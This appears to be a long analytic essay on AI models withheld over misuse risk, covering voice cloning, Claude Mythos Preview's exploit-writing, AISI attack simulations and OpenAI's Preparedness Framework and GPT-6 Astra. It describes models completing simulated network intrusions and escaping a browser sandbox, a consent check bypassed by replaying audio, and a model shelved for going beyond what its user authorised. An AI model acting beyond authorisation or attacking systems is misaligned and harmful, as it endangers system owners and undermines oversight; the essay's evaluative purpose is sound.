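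OpenAI was probably also preparing a product. The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice* (2024) that the company had filed a trademark application ten days before the announcement. In December 2025, OpenAI announced broader access to a service called Custom Voices. Salama (2025) wrote in OpenAI's *Updates for developers building with voice* that the company was limiting the service to "eligible customers" to ensure safe use. The service runs on newer models, so OpenAI has released the capability, though not necessarily Voice Engine itself.

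A company that wants to clone a voice with OpenAI's system today has to apply through OpenAI's sales team. If the company is accepted, OpenAI's developer instructions require two recordings. One is of the speaker reading a fixed sentence, which in English begins "I am the owner of this voice", and the other is the sample to copy, which can be up to 60 seconds long. The system rejects the request if the speaker departs from the script or the two voices do not match. Any developer using OpenAI's API can also create a new voice from a written description, such as "a warm adult voice with a mid-range pitch". This needs no consent recording, because the system has no real person's speech to copy, and OpenAI tells users not to ask for imitations of named people.

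### VALL-E 2 and "human parity"

Microsoft researchers announced VALL-E 2 in June 2024. It converts sound into a sequence of numerical codes and predicts the next code much as a language model predicts the next word. It clones a voice by continuing from a sample of about three seconds. The first VALL-E could get stuck repeating the code for silence. VALL-E 2 checks whether it is repeating itself and, if so, makes a more random choice.

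In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) name two possible misuses of their speech generator: fooling voice-identification systems and impersonating a particular speaker. They published the method and a page of samples but not the model. They also claimed it was the first system of its kind to reach "human parity", by which they meant that its speech scored better than real recordings on three measures: how few words speech-recognition software got wrong, how natural it sounded, and how closely it resembled the speaker.

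The VALL-E 2 researchers based the claim on two collections of speech. LibriSpeech consists of audiobook readings, the kind of material VALL-E 2 was trained on. VCTK contains sentences read aloud by 108 English speakers with varied accents. Twenty native speakers of American English judged 40 test cases from LibriSpeech and 60 from VCTK. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how much each clip resembled a sample of the speaker's voice. The real clips in the comparison were other recordings of the same person.

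| Test | Real recording | VALL-E 2 (better of two versions) |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 4.13 | 4.61 |
| VCTK, 3-second sample | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| VCTK, 5-second sample | 4.53 | 4.28 |
| VCTK, 10-second sample | 4.74 | 4.26 |

On LibriSpeech, the raters found the clones more like the speaker than the speaker's own recordings. On VCTK, the best version only tied with real speech when given a three-second sample, and it scored lower with longer samples. The clones also had more word errors on VCTK than the real recordings on the first attempt. In the three-second test, they had fewer errors than the recordings only when the researchers generated five versions of each sentence and kept the best. The raters did find VALL-E 2's speech slightly more natural than the real recordings in every VCTK test.

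Chen and colleagues also took a measurement relevant to their warning about voice identification, using speaker-recognition software to compare each clone with its sample on a scale from −1 to 1. On LibriSpeech, with a full sentence as the sample, VALL-E 2 scored at most 0.69, against 0.78 for real speech. On VCTK, with three-second samples, it scored at most 0.51, against 0.62 for real speech. So the software measured a difference that the listeners in the LibriSpeech test did not hear. A bank's system might accept the clones anyway, depending on how strict it is, but the researchers did not test one. The capability claim is therefore well supported for short clips of people reading aloud and much less so for phone calls or voice locks, although a scammer may not need parity if the person who answers is frightened and the line is bad.

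Microsoft contradicts online reports that VALL-E 2 has been released. On its *VALL-E Family* page, as of July 2026, the company calls the model "purely a research project" and says it has no plans to put it into a product or expand public access. The page offers recordings but no model to download. Liu gives the same account in *VALL-E 2*, a post for Microsoft's research lab in Asia.

Microsoft's secrecy protects less than it seems to, because Chen and colleagues described a system that others could rebuild at moderate cost. They trained it on 50,000 hours of public audiobook recordings using 16 Nvidia V100 processors, which date from 2017. The parts that convert sound into codes and back came from open-source projects. A version trained on only 10,000 hours did about as well on LibriSpeech.

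### What anyone could already use

Scammers could clone voices without rebuilding OpenAI's Voice Engine. When OpenAI previewed it, the Associated Press noted that several start-ups already sold voice cloning, some to the general public. One of these start-ups, ElevenLabs, had been valued at $1.1 billion two months earlier, according to Entrepreneur. People could also download XTTS, a model that the start-up Coqui had published in 2023, and run it on their own computers with about six seconds of audio.

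By the time OpenAI warned about the election year in March 2024, somebody had already used another company's voice generator in an election. In January, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Pindrop, a company that detects fake audio, traced the voice to ElevenLabs' software. Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, then told NBC News that he had used the software to make the recording for a political consultant, in under 20 minutes and for $1. The US Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal that February, as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* records.

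A year later the barriers were still low. In March 2025 the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products, summarised in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*. The testers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. With ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, they only had to tick a box or similarly declare that they had the right to clone the voice (IT Brew, *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse*, 2025). Consumer Reports concluded that these four had "no meaningful barriers" to cloning someone without consent (quoted in Biometric Update, *'Hi mom, it's me'*).

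The other two companies made more effort. NBC Miami reports that Resemble AI required users to record the voice live, and that the testers bypassed this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required the speaker to read a consent statement aloud. To fake that, an impostor would generally need to clone the voice with another service first.

The investigation covered only six products, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the investigation relied partly on the companies' own reports and that some companies did not reply. Six products are still enough to settle whether scammers could get a working voice cloner, because a scammer needs only one.

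OpenAI's consent recording resembles Descript's and has the same weakness. An impostor could defeat the check fairly easily by using a less strict service to fake a recording of the victim reading the consent sentence. But the impostor would then already have a clone of the victim's voice, and would gain little from OpenAI's version unless it were noticeably better or cheaper to use.

### Losses from fraud

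The best recent official figures on AI and fraud come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims in the United States. Its report for 2025, published in April 2026, was the first with a section on AI. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* lists 22,364 complaints that "contained references to" AI, with losses of $893 million. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) puts losses from all reported internet crime that year at $20.877 billion, so complaints that mentioned AI account for about 4% of the losses.

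These numbers combine voice cloning with other kinds of AI fraud. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* lists voice clones alongside fake social media profiles, forged identity documents and false videos. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams made up $632 million of the AI total. That leaves $261 million for all other AI fraud, including calls in which a scammer uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. AARP, the US organisation for older people, names those calls among the scams in the total but gives no separate figure for them. Some investment scams may also have used cloned voices, so $261 million isn't a firm upper limit on losses from voice cloning.

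The FBI thinks the AI total may be too low, and SecureWorld calls it "a floor". Victims of a good fake may never realise they heard a machine, and many people never report fraud. But the total could also be too high, because a complaint counts if it refers to AI, and a victim of a skilled human impersonator may wrongly suspect a clone. Fraudsters also impersonated distressed relatives by phone long before cloning existed, so even a correct count of cloned calls would overstate the losses the technology added.

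The published figures confirm that the hazard Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft warned about is real. They cannot show whether withholding the models reduced it, because they don't identify which software the criminals used. They also cover only one year, so they show no trend.

### Did the withholding help?

Voice cloning was a real danger, but withholding Voice Engine did little to reduce it because people could already clone a voice elsewhere for a dollar. The expected harm without the model (*N*) was therefore close to the expected harm with general release (*G*), so the marginal risk was small. The same argument applies to VALL-E 2 and, with less certainty, to Voicebox, which came out when the voice-cloning market was newer.

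There was probably some gap between *N* and *G*. OpenAI could have put cloning into ChatGPT, which many millions of people already had on their phones, and some of them might have tried impersonating someone even though they would never have looked for a specialist service. VALL-E 2's results also suggest that it could make better clones from three seconds of audio than earlier systems could, and better clones may fool more people. Nobody has measured either effect.

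Withholding did limited harm for the same reason. Voice cloning helps people who have lost their speech to illness, and they too could turn to other companies when OpenAI or Microsoft withheld its tool.

Defenders of withholding can reply that it gives society time to prepare. OpenAI made this argument in March 2024, when it asked banks to abandon voice recognition and called for policies to protect people's voices, public education about deceptive AI, and better ways to trace where a recording came from. A warning from a well-known company may speed up such work. But OpenAI could have issued the warning and released the tool with consent checks, as it later did, so the argument depends on what the extra delay achieved. Banks, at least, made slow progress. In July 2025, 16 months after the warning, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial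 institutions still accepted a customer's voice as proof of identity. Criminals could use other voice generators during that time.

The other part of the reply is that withholding sets a norm, as Leahy hoped it would when he kept his copy of GPT-2 private. Some evidence supports this. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Microsoft had already held back the first VALL-E over misuse when Meta did the same with Voicebox. OpenAI later withheld Voice Engine, and Microsoft withheld VALL-E 2. When OpenAI opened its cloning service to more customers, it required proof of consent, the safeguard Consumer Reports had asked the whole industry to adopt. Checking consent could prevent more harm than withholding any one of these models did, but only if the firms with the weakest checks adopt it.

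## What did Anthropic claim for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and how much was borne out?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model finds vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use, and writes exploits, which are programs that use those flaws. Anthropic said it was withholding the model because the public could not yet get anything like it. By contrast, when OpenAI held back its voice-cloning tool, anyone could already clone a voice for a dollar.

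Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave technical details the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They describe a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. They also report that Anthropic engineers with no security training set the model to work overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

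Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay for what they used.

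Carlini and colleagues expected models like Mythos Preview to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers can use them to fix code before it ships. They feared that attackers might gain more at first, and wanted the owners of critical software to start repairs before similar models became widely available. Anthropic did not plan a general release of Mythos Preview, but said from the start that it hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

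The company also published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it was Anthropic's first for a model it was not making commercially available. flyingpenguin's critique, *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, points out that the card gives no count of vulnerabilities, so the much-quoted "thousands" comes only from the two web posts. Anthropic could not safely have proved the number in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and attackers could have used the published details to find them.

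### Could the model carry out an attack?

Soon after the announcement, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of around 20 machines. According to The Decoder, a model starts without any passwords and has to work its way to a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

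Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model on general sale at the time, came next with an average of 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs. That version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs. Cooling Tower includes the kind of systems that run industrial equipment, and no model had finished it before.

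Both simulations were easier than a real attack on a careful company, because nobody was defending the network and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Anthropic's own tests show a larger jump. Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into a working exploit, and it succeeded twice. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. According to a footnote, the test ran without some of Firefox's protections, including the one that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so a real attacker would have had more to get past.

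In another test, the researchers ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each run from 1 to 5, where 5 means full control of the program. Opus 4.6's highest grade was a single 3, while Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten targets.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

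That estimate is less independent of Anthropic than it looks. Epoch AI says much of the improvement came from four tests. Anthropic built one and supported the development of two others, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The fourth was AISI's pair of simulations. But AISI had no product to sell, and its results also show a clear advance over Opus 4.6. The claim that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws is well supported, at least for targets that nobody is actively defending.

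### How many of the flaws were real?

The claim about thousands of flaws was harder to check. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had not published false-positive rates or compared the model with existing automated security tools. Without those rates, nobody could tell how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. In comments republished by the institute, she added that refusing even a limited release for independent evaluation kept experts from validating the claims.

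In April, security contractors checked 198 of Claude Mythos Preview's vulnerability reports for Anthropic and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called this impressive but incomplete in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. He wanted to know the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output, because researchers had found that similar models that catch nearly every real flaw also report flaws in correct code. Anthropic had filtered the reports before the contractors saw them. A second copy of the model judged whether each reported flaw was real and important, and only the most serious findings went to the contractors.

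Anthropic published much better figures on 22 May in a progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), and opened a public dashboard that it has since updated. The figures cover only open-source software.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
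| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The two columns aren't fully comparable. Mythos Preview had rated all 1,752 of the flaws people checked by May as high or critical, while the November total covers all severity levels and includes flaws found by other Claude models. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the May totals for reported and patched flaws to a public security mailing list, so an outside record of them exists.

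These figures partly address Khlaaf's point. Of the findings that people checked, fewer than one in ten were false alarms. But Anthropic engaged the security firms that did most of the checking, and its definition of a real flaw is broad. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that duplicates count as real, as do flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because users rarely run the affected code. By November, the firms had examined only about a sixth of the candidates. Nearly two-thirds of the reports that maintainers received came directly from Anthropic without this check, and the company warns that they may contain false positives.

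Severity is the weaker part of the claim. The contractors' 89% agreement in April suggested that Mythos Preview's ratings were reliable. But in a larger review in May, reviewers confirmed that rating for only 62.4% of the flaws the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 flaws with such ratings and projected nearly 3,900 serious ones. The projection holds only if the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones. The unchecked ones may be less serious, because Anthropic says it prioritises the worst.

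The people who maintain the software rated the flaws lower still. About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, compared their ratings with Claude's in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers' ratings are valuable because they know how people use their software, but they had rated only a small share of the findings.

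Garrity also found inconsistencies in Anthropic's records. The dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched, while the detailed ledger behind it listed 202. The ledger also contained 245 withdrawn entries, more than the number fixed, which made him doubt Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the findings were real. This inference is weak because Anthropic withdraws an entry not only if the finding was wrong, but also if it repeats a known problem or if someone edits its details and creates a new entry. The mismatch in the patch count is harder to explain.

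The ledger gives outsiders one solid check. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. The code doesn't reveal the description, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. The hash proves that Anthropic had a particular document, but outsiders can't use it to confirm that the flaw is real until the details come out. By November the ledger had 7,349 entries, most of them still secret.

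The number of publicly recorded findings has grown since the launch. A week after the announcement, VulnCheck searched the CVE list, a public register of software flaws, and found 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers. Only one mentioned Glasswing. According to Anthropic (2026), its findings had received 230 CVE records and 503 security advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub by 2 November. These cover widely used software, including the Linux kernel, the web server nginx and the encryption library OpenSSL.

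The claim that Mythos Preview found thousands of real flaws is therefore well supported. It is plausible that thousands of them are serious, but this has not yet been publicly confirmed. The claim about every major operating system is harder to verify. The dashboard leaves out Windows and macOS because most of their code is not open source, so outsiders would need Microsoft and Apple to publish what they found. Glasswing's partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software by May, but Anthropic reported that number as a total and gave few details.

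### Could other models do the same?

Even with real flaws at stake, withholding Mythos Preview would protect little if people could find them with models already on sale. Anthropic conceded part of this at the outset. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, had found high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked, but they considered it much worse at turning them into exploits.

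AISLE, a security start-up, went further and claimed that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If so, that ability was not unique to Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw that someone else has already found is easier than searching a large program for it, and a search must also avoid producing so many false alarms that the real flaws are missed. Recognising a flaw also doesn't show that a model could write an exploit for it. AISLE's own work is better evidence that others could find such flaws unaided. According to VulnCheck, AISLE discovered a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw.

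Curl, a data-transfer tool that many programs rely on, was a harder test for Mythos Preview because several AI tools had already scanned its code. The model reported five vulnerabilities, and curl's maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Garrity counts three of the others as false alarms and one as an ordinary bug with no effect on security. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw "no evidence" that the model found problems to a more advanced degree than earlier tools. Curl is only one program, though, and because it is among the most heavily examined, there may have been little left to find.

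Other software makers saw much larger effects. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But the partners were also looking much harder than before, with up to $100 million in credits. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs searching OpenBSD alone. A cheaper model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws, but nobody has published a comparison at equal cost.

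Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was unclear, but thought the model raised fewer false alarms and rated severity more accurately, which would save people time. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, and that this was a primary reason for the limited release. The launch announcement had led with the number of flaws found, a less distinctive achievement.

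OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale 16 days later, on 23 April. It was a serious rival in exploitation, and AISI ran it through the same simulations.

| Model | AISI's report | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | 3 of 10 runs | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 April | 2 of 10 runs | None |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 runs | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |

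The early results made the two models look almost equal. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 also did better on shorter hacking tasks, and that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. Epoch AI later explained that AISI had first tested an early internal version of Mythos, while the partners had received the stronger version from the start. Anthropic withheld that stronger version, so the better comparison is 6 runs against 3.

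With only ten runs per model, that difference is weak evidence. If nine successes were spread randomly across 20 runs, one model would lead by three or more about 37% of the time. Only Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, which strengthens the case that it was ahead. So does Epoch AI's wider set of benchmarks, on which GPT-5.5 was only 2 to 3 months ahead of trend. Anthropic still had the stronger model in May, but anyone with an OpenAI account could buy access to one that could complete an attack no model had completed before April.

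GPT-5.5 thus raised the expected harm without Mythos Preview (*N*) and reduced the harm Anthropic could prevent by withholding Mythos Preview. It raised *N* less than an equally capable downloadable model would have, because OpenAI hosts GPT-5.5 and can restrict its use. Its release did not cause an obvious wave of attacks, and Epoch AI mentions that sceptics took this as a reason to worry less about Mythos Preview. That inference is reasonable if the two models were nearly equal, but weaker if Mythos Preview was as far ahead as Epoch AI thinks.

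### What did the head start achieve?

Withholding gave defenders time before attackers could get an equally capable model. The most important deadline was probably the release of an equivalent open-weight model, which nobody could withdraw. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

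If this gap held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would appear between early August and early November 2026. It could take longer, because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. If closed models in general needed 7 months to catch up with it, as Epoch AI's estimate implies, and open models followed 4 to 7 months later, the open-weight equivalent would appear between March and June 2027. Both estimates are rough and depend on past rates of progress continuing.

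No open-weight model appeared to match Mythos Preview by late July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish for download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent leading models. Defenders therefore had at least three and a half months before open-weight models caught up, but only 16 days before OpenAI released a model that could complete The Last Ones.

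By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic pointed out that it was still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before details become public, and that its count had probably missed some patches. It also acknowledged that patching was a bottleneck. Many maintainers are volunteers, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they could not keep up.

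By November maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws of all severities reported to them, up from 6% in May, and a patch protects only those who install it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that something seemed "fishy" about the data. He objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details, which left readers to take the company's word. Keeping unpatched flaws secret is normal and sensible, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's totals until the flaws are patched.

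Companies that could repair their own code moved faster. Mozilla's 271 fixes are the clearest example. Anthropic also reported that business customers had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities within three weeks of getting a new security tool that ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. This suggests that many defenders were short of people and authority to make repairs, and could do a great deal without Mythos Preview.

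Slow patching meant that the delay had achieved less than Anthropic hoped, but it also meant that releasing the model without safeguards would have been more dangerous, because so many known flaws were still open and Mythos Preview was especially good at exploiting flaws. Anthropic's own search added to the danger, because anyone who stole its unpublished reports would have a list of weaknesses in widely used software.

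Anthropic chose who benefited from the head start. When it expanded the project, it picked organisations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible while limiting access, but it also gave some large technology companies a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy. Everyone else could still use weaker models to look for flaws, as Carlini and colleagues urged.

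Nobody yet knows how many attacks the head start prevented. The patches are a benefit, and the Firefox fixes alone protect many users. But Anthropic could have obtained some of those patches by funding a search for flaws with Opus 4.6. The restriction's added benefit was that, for a few months, it kept most attackers from using Mythos Preview to write exploits.

### Does the release of Fable 5 discredit the warning?

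In June 2026, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse. It released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, which Epoch AI noted was modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks. Public access to Fable 5 was suspended for about 18 days.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies' claims, argued that such an early release discredited the April warning, because the company should not have been selling the technology in June if it had been too dangerous for the public in April. Two months is a short time for repairing software, and maintainers had patched only a small fraction of the flaws by then. A company that needed revenue would also have had a reason to judge its new safeguards good enough.

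The reply to Marcus is that Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, because it lacked adequate safeguards, and instead released a similar model with new ones. Anthropic had announced this plan in April, when it said its eventual goal was the general release of similar models. Marcus's argument would be much stronger if Anthropic had said that no safeguard could make such a model fit for public use.

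Anthropic kept the same division in the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to mythos.one's unofficial guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the company describes them as one model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 refuses high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences, or passes them to a weaker Opus model. Approved defenders and researchers can use Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions. If this works as described, a member of the public who asks Fable 5.1 for an exploit gets at most the help an Opus model would give, but can still use most of the model's other abilities.

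On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had developed safeguards strong enough to prevent such models from being misused, yet it released Fable 5 within weeks. The same post promised a general release "in the near future", so the safeguards may have been nearly ready by then. The company may instead have lowered its standard.

An independent test could help to distinguish these explanations. Testers would try to get Fable 5 to write the exploits that Mythos Preview could write, and record how often the safeguards stopped them. If the safeguards usually failed, either the release was reckless or the danger was smaller than Anthropic had claimed. If they held, the early release would be weak evidence against the April warning, because the public would not have received the capability Anthropic had warned about.

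Anthropic still restricts that capability. On 6 October 2026 it introduced three access tiers for security professionals, who must apply and show that they qualify. The programme covers Mythos 5.1, and existing Glasswing members move into its Specialized Access tier.

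## What else was held back in 2026, and for what reasons?

On 16 April 2026, nine days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI launched a biology model called GPT-Rosalind for approved customers only. By the end of September, OpenAI had delayed a second model and shelved a third, and Meta had delayed one too. Between April and September, OpenAI's stated concern shifted from what customers might do with a model to what a model might do on its own.

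| OpenAI model | What OpenAI held back in 2026 | Main hazard it gave | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | From 16 April, access for anyone except approved US businesses | Biological misuse | From 11 September, eligible organisations in any country could get access |
| GPT-6 Astra | From 7 August, parts of its development and release | Hacking, by users or by the model itself | Release on 3 September, with the strongest hacking functions reserved for testers |
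| GPT-6.1 Astra | On 28 September, the whole model | Going beyond what its user had authorised | Release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November |

The US government requested or ordered some of that year's restrictions. In June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". Anthropic had already revoked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a Commerce Department directive.

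### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI restricted access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology and drug discovery. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), customers had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, maintain controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff. Amgen and Moderna were among the first to get access. Yunyun Wang, who leads OpenAI's life sciences products, said the aim was to get the most use from the model while reducing the potential for misuse. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) added that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI, but their appeal concerned biological AI in general and is not evidence about this model.

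OpenAI's published tests measure how useful GPT-Rosalind is to researchers. It beat GPT-5.4, one of the company's general-purpose models, on 6 of 11 tasks in the LABBench2 benchmark. In another test, it predicted what unpublished RNA sequences would do, and the best of its ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. Neither result shows how much the model would help someone make a weapon, or how much more it would help than GPT-5.4.

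OpenAI made only a mild danger claim. It mentioned "strong safeguards against biological misuse" but did not describe a catastrophe that general release would cause. It also gave everyone a free plug-in that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. Restricting access probably cost OpenAI little revenue, because the model's natural customers were drug companies and research institutes anyway.

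### How OpenAI turns a test result into a decision

OpenAI made its next decisions under written rules, which it first published in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

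Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards while developing it, whether or not it plans a release. The decision then goes through five steps.

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. It treats the results as a lower bound.
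2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for a deeper study first, for example by outside experts.
3. For a model over a threshold, staff list the ways severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that those safeguards work.
4. The group judges whether the remaining risk is low enough and recommends release, more testing or different conditions.
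5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. The board of directors can reverse it.

These rules leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. The company sets target scores for its automated tests in advance, but the advisory group makes a "holistic judgment", and management can act without the group. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must then say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

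Coggins, Saeri and colleagues argue in the title of their 2025 paper that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse. Both criticisms are fair, because a model with the same test scores could be released or withheld depending on how management views the safeguards. But the rules still make danger claims easier to judge, because OpenAI defined the Critical level for hacking about 16 months before it had a model that might reach it, and so could not have written the definition to suit that model.

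### GPT-6 Astra and "cannot rule out"

A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that "we cannot rule out" this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. The phrase puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe. It means that the tests so far had not shown that Astra fell short, not that Astra had met either condition.

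The Preparedness Framework has no "cannot rule out" category, so it is unclear what the phrase commits OpenAI to. The Framework requires extra controls during development for any model that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, which plausibly included Astra. The strictest rule applies once a model has reached Critical, and requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. By saying only that it could not rule out the Critical level, OpenAI accepted the duty to add controls without clearly accepting the duty to halt development.

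OpenAI's actions matched that reading. It paused the Astra work that did not meet new security requirements and continued the rest. It began monitoring every use of Astra that allowed the model to act through software tools, and said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. In 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the Framework before any model became Critical, and on 18 August 2026 it was still preparing that update.

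On 1 September OpenAI dropped its earlier qualification and declared Astra Critical. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

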